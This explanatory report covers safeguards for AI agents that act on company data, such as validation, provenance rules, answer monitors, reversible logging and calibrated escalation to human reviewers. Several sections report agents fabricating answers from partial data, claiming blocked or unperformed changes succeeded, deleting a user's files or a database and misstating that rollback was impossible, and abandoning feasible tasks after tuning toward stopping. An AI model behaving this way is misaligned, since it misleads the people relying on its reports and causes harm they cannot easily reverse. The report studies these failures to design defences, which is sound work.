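| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Validation on arrival | Blank fields, impossible values, lost rows, old dates | Plausible wrong values |
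| Independent evidence | Mistyped amounts, closed bank accounts | Errors that someone copied into both records |
| Check of the proposed write | Invented invoices, amounts from the wrong row | Wrong values copied faithfully from the right row |
| Log and undo | Errors that come to light later | Payments and messages that nobody can take back |

### Validating data on arrival

Data validation runs automatic tests on a file before any other program uses it. According to *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026), the usual tests check for blank cells, duplicates, values outside a set range and unusual distributions. Many of them test a column as a whole, so a file can pass with errors in individual rows. For example, if a rule requires a bank account in at least 99% of rows, a file of 10,000 invoices can pass with 100 accounts missing.

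Rules for single rows are stricter, but they still catch only values that look wrong. *Autonomous ETL Pipelines for Salesforce M&A Consolidation* (Shaik, Sultana and Shaik, 2026) tested such rules on synthetic customer records from two merging companies. The rules caught every negative amount and every reference to a nonexistent account, and they flagged no correct record. But they caught only 17 of 755 swapped names (2.3%), because a swapped name still looks valid. A range check would also miss a correct amount attached to the wrong supplier. Even without the rules, the receiving database would have rejected about 1,000 bad records per run, so the rules' successes matter less than they seem to.

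Shaik and colleagues also flag unusually large revenues to catch unit errors. Their test takes the logarithm of each figure and flags any logarithm that exceeds the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles. If the middle half of a company's invoices run from $500 to $3,000, the limit is about $44,000, and the mistaken $14,800 passes. The company could instead test each supplier separately. If the middle half of this supplier's invoices run from $1,200 to $1,800, the limit drops to about $3,300 and the test flags the error. This works only for suppliers with enough past invoices.

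Other rules compare rows with each other, for example by requiring every invoice from one supplier to show the same bank account. *Strength Is Not Value* (2026) points out that a given rule is structurally unable to expose some errors. The bank account rule can't expose a wrong account if the supplier has only one invoice, or if all of its invoices show the same outdated account. A fair detection rate counts these errors as misses.

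Totals and counts protect against lost data. In the system that Shaik and colleagues built, every source record must end up either in the new database or on a list of rejected records, and the amounts must have the same total before and after the transfer. These comparisons can't catch a mistyped invoice, because the error changes both totals equally.

Some faults show up only across a batch of records. A customer record is allowed to have a blank email address, so checking each row separately won't catch a faulty program that erases thousands of addresses. Shaik and colleagues' system measures the share of blank addresses in each hourly batch and holds the whole batch if that share is more than four standard deviations above normal.

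A freshness check rejects records older than a set age. The *ChurnBench* results suggest that this limit should depend on how often each kind of record changes. The check also has to use the date when the relevant field was last confirmed, because a recent edit to a supplier's phone number doesn't show that anyone confirmed the bank account.

Validation often fails in practice because it raises too many false alarms. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), which describes work at Meta, found this problem with existing methods, especially in datasets with many columns. If each of 1,000 columns has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per day, the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%. Looser tests miss more errors. In an invented example from Chen and colleagues, a test accepts a batch of hotel bookings with a missing email address, which crashes another program, and later rejects a batch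 over a rare but valid guest category.

The PrismaDV system reads the code that will use the data and writes tests for what that code needs. On 60 tasks, it beat other methods by more than 26 points on a 100-point score that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. It may help less with agents, because an agent decides what to read as it goes and there may be no fixed code to analyze.

### Comparing a fact with other evidence

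Validation can't show whether a plausible amount is correct, so the agent needs something to compare it with. ToxicBench, which Tao and Yin released in September 2026, tests whether agents make such comparisons and whether doing so helps. In the benchmark, software between the agent and its tools changes a tool's output but leaves the source table correct. It may multiply a total, attach a figure to the wrong name, swap the meanings of two columns or supply an outdated description. The tables in the main tests have at most 12 rows, so the agent can easily reread them.

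A GPT model did 118 tasks in three software frameworks, once with correct returns and once with altered ones. The last column covers only runs in which an altered return reached the agent.

| Framework | Success, correct returns | Success, altered returns | Drop in points | Adopted the wrong answer without noticing or checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 32 | 38% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 39 | 53% |
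| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 26 | 27% |

Wrong labels were among the more harmful alterations. In a smaller test with three models, agents succeeded in 59% of tasks when a figure had the wrong label, and they made a relevant check in only 21% of the runs where the wrong label appeared. They succeeded in 96% of tasks when the software swapped the meanings of columns.

Tao and Yin then compared ways of giving an agent a second chance. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 118 tasks and altered only the first relevant return.

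| Method | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 16.9 seconds |
| Two separate attempts, using the second answer | 100% | 35.9 seconds |
| A second attempt that checks the first answer | 90% | 33.6 seconds |
| The same, with a checklist of ranges, units, labels and sources | 97% | 39.8 seconds |

Plain repetition succeeded every time because the fault had passed, so the second attempt could read correct data even without being told to check. The 90% score for checking without a checklist is probably too low. On a sample of 20 tasks, human graders marked all of that method's answers right, but the automatic scorer accepted only 16. Checking prompts may therefore work about as well as repetition, but the test provides no evidence that they work better.

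A smaller experiment isolated the effect of the data on second attempts. Agents answered 24 questions about penguins, cars and bicycle rentals. For each question, they then made two second attempts by starting over and two by reviewing the earlier work. With correct data, agents were right 48 times out of 48 when they started over and 47 times when they reviewed. When the altered data contained no trace of the right answer, they scored 0 out of 48 with either method.

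Checking also failed when the fault could recur. Tao and Yin altered each relevant return with a probability between 25% and 100%, and ran the three two-attempt methods 1,572 times in all. In 101 runs, the agent made a relevant check and still adopted the wrong answer. In 78 of those runs, every relevant check returned altered data. In each of the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered data, but that data may not have been enough to settle the question. So a logged check is weak evidence that the agent's answer is right.

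If the source itself is wrong, rereading it returns the same mistake, as in the condition where agents scored 0 out of 48. Rereading worked perfectly against a temporary fault, but it would prevent none of the wrong payments in the earlier estimate.

Tao and Yin distinguish redoing a calculation from checking a new source. An agent that adds up the same column with new code has only redone the calculation. None of their 133 original tasks offered a new source, so ToxicBench can't measure how well agents use independent evidence, such as a purchase order or a statement from the supplier.

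Comparing two independent records can reveal a conflict but not which record is wrong. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 invoice amounts are wrong, and so are 1% of the amounts on the matching purchase orders. If the errors are independent, about 198 pairs will disagree because one amount is wrong, and the invoice will be right in about half of them. About one pair will have errors in both amounts, and those amounts will usually disagree too. The comparison loses its value if a clerk filled in one record by copying the other.

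Agents often handle conflicts between sources badly. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models tasks that involved faulty tools but could still be solved. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51% of all tasks and 46% of those in which sources conflicted. GPT-5.4 solved 35% of the conflict tasks. Failures came more from misjudging what had gone wrong than from making too few tool calls, and models completed many of the failed tasks when given specific hints about how to recover.

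It is useful to tell an agent which record to prefer when two disagree. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models for the status of a support ticket that the ticket system listed as solved, after planting chat messages claiming that someone had reopened it. Sixteen models reported the ticket as open at least once, accounting for 47 of the 57 runs. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 noted that the ticket system disagreed with the chat and still followed the chat. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the ticket system in all three of its runs.

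The messages were deliberate traps, but an honest colleague's outdated message could look the same. Sadon and colleagues advise that agents follow the record the company relies on and tell the user about the conflict. For accidental errors, telling the user matters more, since the official record may be the outdated one.

### Checking the proposed write

Before a payment goes out, software can check where its details came from. DAPLab (2026) built a tool for this called Data Flow Control. In its main example, an agent reads a table of receipts and fills in a table of tax-deductible expenses. One rule requires every expense to come from the receipt with the same number, which stops the agent from inventing expenses. Another limits the deduction to 50% if the receipt is for a meal. An ordinary rule on the expense table can't enforce this limit, because the word "meal" appears only in the receipt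 table.

The tool adds the rules to the agent's database command, so the database checks them as it runs the command. In DAPLab's example, the rule adds 0.11 milliseconds to a 100-millisecond query. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to other tool calls. When an agent reorders a shirt, for instance, the product number has to come from the shirt's row in the customer's order history. If the agent uses any other product number, even a valid one, the software blocks the call before it takes effect and tells the agent which records it may use.

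A similar rule for invoices could require the amount and the bank account to come from the same row. That would catch a correct amount that the agent had attached to the wrong supplier, which a range check misses. If the row contains the wrong amount, the payment still passes, because the agent copied it correctly. The method also works best on one command at a time, and DAPLab lists data that passes through an intermediate table as an unsolved problem.

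A second AI model is a poor substitute for such a rule. DAPLab asked two leading models whether database commands broke the meal rule. Half of the commands did. Neither model got more than 50% right in any setting, and GPT-5.5 reached its score by rejecting every command. Each setting had only ten commands, but the rule was simple enough that a useful checker should have done better than chance.

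### A monitor for the agent's answers

Some checks must work on free text, which has no table columns to test. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford built a monitor for this purpose in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (November 2026), a fault-injection study. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and made tools fail in nine ways over 2,100 runs. Some failures produced an error message, such as a refusal to open a file, while others returned only part of the data.

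Depending on the model, 6% to 26% of runs ended in a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact, which Kaynar and colleagues call a confident fabrication. The term includes answers calculated correctly from bad data. For example, one agent reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows" when it had received only half of them and the true total was $48,750.

The type of fault mattered more than the model. Agents fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs with partial data, but in 15.3% of runs where the system denied them access to a file. In 91% of runs with partial or malformed data, they repeated the call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues then kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Fabrication fell from 35.2% with misleading partial data to 16.0% with a plain refusal, and correct answers rose from 42.0% to 60.5%. A tool that can detect that its data is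 incomplete should therefore return an error instead of partial data.

The monitor uses both a stronger model and ordinary code. The model watches the agent's steps once an error has appeared, and the code examines the final answer. The code checks whether the answer's main figures appear in the tool returns and recalculates simple totals, counts and averages. The model then checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one asked. If a check fails, the agent gets an explanation and one chance to revise.

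With the monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Fabrication fell proportionally less with partial data, from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs, the monitor did not intervene because no error had appeared. Comparing the answer with the data wouldn't reveal the missing rows either, because an answer based on half the rows agrees with everything the agent received.

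A mistyped invoice would get past the monitor for the same reason. The $14,800 appears in the tool return, and any total that includes it adds up. An instruction never to invent data didn't help with partial data either, because the agent hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

### Logging the write and keeping it reversible

After a write, someone has to check what changed, because the agent's own report isn't reliable enough. Sadon and colleagues blocked every change their agents attempted, and in most tasks told the agents that the changes were blocked. The agents still made false claims in 290 of 2,304 answered runs, most often that a blocked change had gone through. In one task, agents told a clinic in 10 of 57 runs that a patient's record had been updated when it hadn't. Sadon and colleagues recommend keeping the log outside the model and checking the system itself after the agent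 reports a change.

Checking that the system did what the agent intended won't catch a $14,800 payment that should have been $1,480 if the agent read the wrong amount. But if the log records which row and version the agent read, staff can find every payment that used the wrong value once someone discovers the error.

Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, borrows four techniques from databases and file systems to make changes reversible. A journal records each operation before it happens. Versioned data keeps the old value when a new one arrives. An append-only log never overwrites anything, so a correction becomes a new entry. Read-only backups are copies that the agent can't change.

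Recovery also shouldn't depend on the agent that made the mistake. Vanlightly describes how Google's Gemini command-line agent tried to create a folder, didn't notice that it had failed, and destroyed a user's files by trying to move them there. It couldn't restore them, and its picture of where the files were no longer matched the disk. In another case, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a database and told the database's owner that a rollback was impossible, but the owner tried one and it worked.

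Restoring a backup doesn't necessarily remove an error in the source data. If a clerk mistyped an invoice last month, yesterday's backup contains the same mistake, and restoring it also erases today's correct entries.

Some writes, such as emails and many payments, can't be undone. A company can hold payments in a queue and release them once a day, so that staff can delete a wrong payment before it goes out. The delay helps only if something exposes the error before the release, and a supplier's monthly statement will usually arrive too late.

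### The case for safeguards in the data environment

Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Columbia's DAPLab want protections like these in the systems around the agent. Their paper, *Agentic Data Environments*, uses "data environment" for everything an agent works with, including databases, files, running programs and outside services. They reason that the benefits of automation build up gradually over many successful tasks, while one failure can be sudden, expensive and hard to reverse, and that improving average reliability doesn't limit how bad the worst failure can be.

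DAPLab adds that today's systems were built for human users, who work slowly and apply judgment. An agent can change several systems before anyone notices, and nobody can hold it accountable afterward. A rule in the database applies even when the model makes a mistake, whereas a prompt relies on that same model to enforce its instructions.

The proposal has two main safeguards. Data flow control limits how an agent may use and combine data. Branching gives the agent an isolated copy of the environment to try its changes in. The company then keeps or discards the copy. For example, a payment agent could fill in a whole month's ledger on a branch, and staff could compare the totals with the supplier's statement before accepting the changes.

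Database branching isn't ready for heavy use by agents. Ang and colleagues tested five database systems on workloads that create many short-lived branches, and none completed the test. In one experiment with 1,000 steps, Neon completed 3%, and DoltgreSQL completed 17% before a two-hour limit. A company that needs one branch per payment run would put far less load on these systems. The harder problem is that a database branch doesn't include the agent's files and programs, or outside services. Ang and colleagues have a prototype that copies files and memory quickly, but a bank would have to offer its own trial version of a payment.

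The argument is strongest for actions that break a rule someone can write down, such as deleting a live database or claiming an expense without a receipt. It is weaker for source errors, because data flow control can guarantee that $14,800 came from the right row but not that the figure in that row is correct. DAPLab also claims that companies won't adopt agents widely while catastrophes remain possible. This seems too strong, since companies have long relied on spreadsheets that nearly always contain errors.

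Ang and colleagues also want the environment to help agents find the right information. This could do more about source errors, for example by helping an agent find the purchase order it needs to correct an invoice. They built a test of more than 1,000 questions over about 40 million documents and datasets. None of seven leading models got more than 23% right, mostly because they failed to find the data they needed.

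### Delay and false alarms

In Tao and Yin's test, a second attempt added about 19 seconds per task, and checking with the full checklist added 23. For 10,000 invoices processed one after another, that comes to about 53 and 64 extra hours. Running agents in parallel would avoid much of the waiting but not the extra computing. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run to supervise agents that took about 11 steps. Rules in the database add almost no time or computing by comparison, but someone has to write them and keep them up to date.

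False alarms can cancel out much of a check's benefit. In an early version of the monitor, a model judged whether each answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 39 were correct and 46 were wrong. The later version relies more on code and lets the agent resubmit, so a false alarm usually delays a correct answer instead of blocking it. Even so, the share of runs in which Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly was 5.7 percentage points lower with the monitor than without it. In a payment system, a false alarm means a supplier with a correct invoice gets paid late.

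Because of these costs, applying every check to every write makes little sense. A company could run simple rules on all 10,000 invoices and look for independent evidence only when a payment would be hard to recover, such as a first payment to a new bank account or an amount far above the supplier's usual bill. It can correct a wrong note in a versioned database at the next reconciliation.

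## Whether agents should show calibrated doubt before acting

Checking every payment thoroughly costs too much, so a company has to choose which ones a person should review. The agent could help by stating, before each payment, how likely the payment is to be right, and a person would check the doubtful ones. This works only if an agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it is right, and in tests from 2026 it was often a poor one.

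### Measuring calibration

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the payments it is 90% sure about should be correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the common ways to measure calibration.

Suppose an agent makes 100 payments and states its confidence in each:

| Stated confidence | Payments | Right | Actual accuracy | Gap |
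|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | 72 | 90% | 9 points |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |

- **Expected calibration error** averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the payments. Here it is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.072. A perfectly calibrated agent scores 0.
- **The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right payment and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong payment made at 99% confidence adds 0.98, while a right one adds almost nothing. The average here is 0.126, and lower is better.
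- **AUROC** is the chance that a random right payment got a higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. This agent scores 0.68.

Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. An agent that states 84% confidence for every payment, and gets 84 of 100 right, has a calibration error of zero. But its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which payments to review. The agent in the table is worse calibrated but more useful, because its 20 doubtful payments include 8 of the 16 errors, while 20 random payments would include about three.

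Confidence in single steps is also a poor guide to success on a whole task. Suppose an agent gets the amount right in 90% of payments and the bank account right in 90%. Both will be right in 81% of payments if the errors are independent, in 90% if they always fall on the same payments, and in 80% if they never do. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The confidence the agents stated during a task did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

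### Confidence in the data, the reasoning and the action

A single confidence figure can mix up three things. In the invoice example, they are:

- **The data:** whether the supplier really billed $14,800.
- **The reasoning:** whether the agent chose the right row and applied the discount correctly.
- **The action:** whether the company should make this payment now, which depends on who has approved it and whether someone has already paid.

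An agent may be 99.9% sure that it copied the cell correctly but have no idea whether the value in the cell is right. If it reports 99.9% confidence, it could mislead people into thinking the payment is almost certainly correct. An agent that doubts the data needs to check another record, such as the purchase order. If it doubts its reasoning, it needs to redo the calculation, and if it doubts the action, it needs to ask someone with the authority to decide.

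Lin and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's own lack of knowledge from the uncertainty that tools and surroundings add, which they say introspection on the model cannot estimate. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that agents report several uncertainty signals at each step instead of one. For accidental data errors, the chance that the data is right matters most, but it is also what an agent is worst placed to judge.

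### When to ask a person

A simple rule determines when asking a reviewer is worth the cost. Let p be the chance that the data is right, L the loss from a wrong write, c the cost of asking, and d the share of errors the reviewer catches. Assume the agent's reasoning is sound, so a payment is wrong only when the data is wrong.

If the agent pays without asking, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the company pays c every time and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, for an expected cost of c + (1 − d)(1 − p)L. Asking is cheaper when

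d(1 − p)L > c

which is the same as p < 1 − c/(dL).

Suppose a wrong payment costs $5,000, a review costs $20 of someone's time, and the reviewer catches 56% of errors, as students did when they inspected spreadsheets. The agent should then ask for a review whenever its confidence that the payment is correct is below 99.3%. At 99% confidence, a review saves an average of $28 and costs $20. At 99.5%, it saves only $14.

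The confidence an agent needs to act without asking should rise with the loss a mistake would cause. If the mistake would be overpaying a $1,480 invoice by 3%, or about $44, the agent should ask only when its confidence is below about 20%.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the simpler threshold 1 − c/L, which assumes that the reviewer is always right and comes to 99.6% with the same figures. The threshold is lower when the reviewer is less reliable, because asking helps less.

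The rule also assumes that reviewers never turn a correct payment into a wrong one. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) covers a different case, in which a more senior agent takes over the task and gets it right with probability q. At the last step, the agent should hand over the task if its confidence is below q − c/L. If the senior agent is right 95% of the time, that threshold is 94.6%, so an agent that is 97% sure should keep the task. The original rule is a better fit for a reviewer who only compares the amount with the supplier's invoice than for one who redoes the work.

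*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that when reviewers have time for only a fixed number of cases, they should take the ones where review has the largest expected saving. These aren't always the cases with the lowest confidence. Before the cost of asking, reviewing a payment with $200 at stake at 90% confidence saves about $11, while reviewing one with $50,000 at stake at 99% confidence saves $280.

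### The cost of false confidence

The rule fails if the agent's confidence is wrong. Suppose an agent reports 99.5% confidence but is right only 80% of the time. Because 99.5% is above the threshold, it pays without asking. A review would have saved an average of 0.56 × 0.2 × $5,000 = $560 and cost $20, so skipping it loses an average of $540.

Too little confidence costs much less than too much in this example, because a wrong payment costs 250 times as much as a question. If an agent is right 99.9% of the time but reports 95%, it asks for a review that costs $20 and saves $2.80, which wastes about $17. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises as a constant bias grows in either direction.

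A threshold as high as 99.3% is also hard to verify. To be 95% sure that an agent's "certain" payments meet it, a company would have to check about 420 of them against outside records and find no errors.

### How overconfident agents are

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models tried to fix 100 real software problems. Another agent, running on the same model that wrote the fix, then read each proposed fix and estimated the chance that it worked.

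| Model | Fixes that worked | Average predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |

The tasks were hard, which left plenty of room for overconfidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy must be much narrower on routine payments that are nearly always right. The estimates also barely separated good fixes from bad ones, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58, which is more worrying for choosing what to review.

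Doubt that arose during a task was no more useful. GPT and Claude usually became less confident as they worked, but their confidence fell by about the same amount whether or not the fix succeeded.

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the fix was correct, reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT lowered all its estimates by about the same amount, and a standard statistical correction reduced its error further, to 0.01. A company that keeps records can therefore fix a steady bias easily. If payments marked 99.5% turn out to be right 80% of the time, its software can treat 99.5% as 80%. That correction leaves the order of the payments unchanged, so it can't help separate right payments from wrong ones if the agent is equally confident in both. The search for bugs could help with this, because it lowered Claude's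 and Gemini's confidence more on failed fixes than on good ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

Models also differ in how much doubt makes them ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and let them act or ask. GPT-5-mini asked half the time when the accuracy was about 53%. The fitted trend implies that two models would ask more than half the time even at 100%. Neither size nor model family predicted the accuracy at which a model asked half the time. When models weren't given the accuracy figure, they overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

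Telling models that a wrong answer carried four times the penalty of a question helped them choose between acting and asking, mainly when they could also reason at length. The share of correct choices rose from 62% to 79% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 65% to 87% for GPT-5-mini. After further training on worked examples of the penalty calculation, Qwen chose correctly almost every time. Without the accuracy figure, Qwen made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. Models can evidently learn the rule for when to ask, but estimating accuracy is harder for them.

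### Search tools, code tools and training

The kind of tool an agent uses affects its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three conditions: without tools, with a tool described only in its instructions, and with the same tool after training to use it. The table gives the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong, so lower is better.

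| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, instructions only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (single facts) | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (several facts) | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

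Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less so. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something. The agent may then treat having found results, or just having searched, as a sign that its answer is right. Even with code, the model was about 87% to 89% confident when it was wrong.

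They group database queries with code, because a query gives a fixed result and fails visibly if the agent writes it badly. But when the stored data is wrong, a query is more like a search, because it gives no sign of the error. If the database contains $14,800 where it should contain $1,480, the query runs normally and returns $14,800.

Training can reduce this overconfidence. Xuan and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers and for confidence that matched the outcome. They then compared these models with ones trained to search in the usual way, using factual questions from outside the training data.

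| Model | Calibration error, usual training | Calibration error, new training | Accuracy, usual | Accuracy, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.610 | 0.192 | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.441 | 0.150 | 40.7% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.287 | 0.106 | 42.2% | 41.8% |

AUROC also rose for all three models, so the training did more than lower every estimate. The results depended heavily on the details of the reward. Another version gave right and wrong answers the same reward when the model stated no confidence in them. Qwen2.5-3B trained with that version had an almost perfect calibration error of 0.027, but its accuracy fell to 21.2%. A company that compared agents by calibration alone would have preferred the less accurate one.

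These models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and the questions had short answers that researchers could check. The same training helped less when models used a code tool on hard math problems, where the calibration error on AIME 2024 fell only from 0.692 to 0.573. Nobody has shown that such training teaches an agent to doubt a wrong entry in a company's private records.

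### Recognizing a problem and responding to it

An agent can notice a problem and still handle it badly. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, a Salesforce study, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running GPT-5.5 tasks that it could not properly complete. In one, it had to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent recognized the obstacle in 54 of 64 such tasks, but its response was fully correct in only 26.

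A fully correct response had to identify the obstacle, avoid inventing a result, and formally abandon the task for the right reason, so some of the 28 other cases may have been harmless failures to follow the procedure. The gap is still large, so a test of whether agents notice problems would overstate how safely they act.

Chen and colleagues then tried to improve the agent by automatically changing its harness, the prompts and control software around the model. When they selected changes only by how well the agent stopped on blocked tasks, its score on the retail tasks used for selection rose from 42.2% to 60.9%. On new retail tasks, the agent handled 8 of 32 blocked tasks correctly, the same number as before the changes, and its success on feasible tasks fell from 59.4% to 28.1%.

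Selecting for both goals avoided that loss. The agent completed 59.4% of the new feasible tasks, never wrongly abandoned one, and handled 10 of the 32 blocked tasks correctly. The two extra successes could easily be luck, because each task was run only once. All versions failed the 11 new retail tasks in which the obstacle became apparent only after the agent had begun. A wrong invoice amount also usually becomes apparent only after the agent has begun, if at all.

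*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was fine to complete, and the other differed by a single detail that made it wrong to proceed. On average, models were right 80.6% of the time when they should act and 59.1% of the time when they should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. An agent that always acts or always refuses would score zero on that measure.

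Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight kinds of problem. In one example, a file's details gave its version as 2024 while the official registry listed 2025. On average, models got both cases in a conflicting-evidence pair right only 28% of the time, mostly because they acted when they shouldn't have. An invoice that doesn't match its purchase order is the same kind of conflict.

The models refused or asked first 63% of the time before making a change, and 62% of the time when the task was only to report information. Under the rule for asking, they should be much more willing to ask before a change that would do serious harm if it were wrong.

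Liu and colleagues also found that agents sometimes acted and then told the user that they hadn't. This happened in 2.6% of the runs in which the agent should have abstained. It is worse than a plain mistake because the false report leaves the user with no reason to reverse the action. The study tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models may do better, but greater general ability isn't a reason to assume so, because within each model, success on one half of a pair went with slightly less success on the other.

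### The case for showing doubt

Kaddour and colleagues give the practical argument for calibrated doubt. If an agent's estimates are reliable, a company can send the doubtful work to people and accept the rest automatically. They add that the same arrangement is dangerous if the estimates are poor.

The gain can be large. Suppose 100 of 10,000 invoices are wrong, each error costs $5,000, and the other figures are as before. Reviewing every invoice costs $200,000 and prevents $280,000 of losses, for a net gain of $80,000. Now suppose the agent's confidence can be used to pick out 1,000 invoices that contain 80 of the errors. Reviewing only those costs $20,000 and prevents $224,000 of losses, for a net gain of $204,000. The agent only needs to sort invoices by their likelihood of error better than chance.

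Showing doubt is also less disruptive than telling an agent to distrust its tools, because the agent can use a tool's value and still report a conflict. Telling agents to distrust their tools made them less accurate when the tools were right. At present, agents seldom report conflicts. In tests by Yang and colleagues, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a wrong value included a warning.

### Too many questions

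Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) warn in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than manual work. They removed three to five necessary details from each of 300 programming and database tasks and let agents ask for them. Four leading models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks when given every detail, but fewer than 40% when they had to ask for the missing ones.

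Depending on the model and the type of task, the agents uncovered 14% to 61% of the missing details, and only 26% to 57% of their questions concerned a real gap. Failing to ask was the bigger problem in this test, because one unresolved gap was enough to fail a task.

The rule for asking already limits needless questions, since the agent should ask only when the benefit outweighs the burden. Training can also help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for finding gaps without asking unnecessary questions, and it improved at both and at the tasks themselves.

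Companies can also manage agents' questions better. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one busy person. They prove that no ranking of questions based on each agent's task alone is always best, because answering one question delays the others. In 864 simulated cases, their method for coordinating the questions cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules. After asking a question, an agent in their model can do other work, keep searching for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds one. A payment agent could do the same with a doubtful invoice while it pays the others. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly. That assumption is the weak point of human approval, which the next objection addresses.

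### Approval by habit

In Hembree's *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (2026), Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues that people can't sustain careful review of agents' actions. He compares reviewers to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. He says they do a good job at first, then an okay one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." Hembree points out that Amazon sells services for running agents and benefits if customers drop human approval.

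Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone proves little, since most requests are probably safe. But in a study that an outside firm ran for Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

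The rule's threshold falls from 99.3% to 97.1% if reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, and to 92% if they catch 5%. In the example with 1,000 doubtful invoices, catching 5% of the errors would prevent $20,000 of losses, which equals the cost of the reviews.

The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than an employee paying real bills. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. That check looks for destructive or unauthorized actions, so it probably wouldn't stop a payment that the user requested to a known supplier but that was for the wrong amount. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

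Because people approve requests out of habit, agents should ask less often and ask better questions. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans they were shown, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some no doubt just wanted a different plan, but the difference suggests that people do read requests that look worth reading. Instead of just "Approve payment?", which is easy to click through, an agent could say that this supplier's invoices usually run to about $1,500 and this one is for $14,800, so the reviewer knows what to check. A company can also measure how often its reviewers catch errors by occasionally inserting a payment it knows is wrong, and adjust the threshold for asking accordingly.

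Brandwine instead proposes making a named person answerable for everything an agent does, backed by narrow permissions, automatic limits and full logs. This may encourage people to set agents up carefully, but it doesn't get a wrong payment back.

### Doubt that doesn't change the action

Several studies suggest that an agent's doubts may not affect what it does. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) found that, in games with hidden information, a model's stated belief and its chosen move can disagree. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that, in simple grid worlds, models often held the relevant information more reliably than their behavior showed. In *AgentAbstain*, among failures where evidence of a problem appeared during the task, agents had already received that evidence in 74% of cases. In one case, GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document confidential,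 then reproduced the protected content.

Better calibration wouldn't necessarily close this gap. The agents in the two harnesses that Chen and colleagues selected for retail tasks were about equally good at stating whether a task was feasible, but one completed 28.1% of the new feasible tasks and the other 59.4%.

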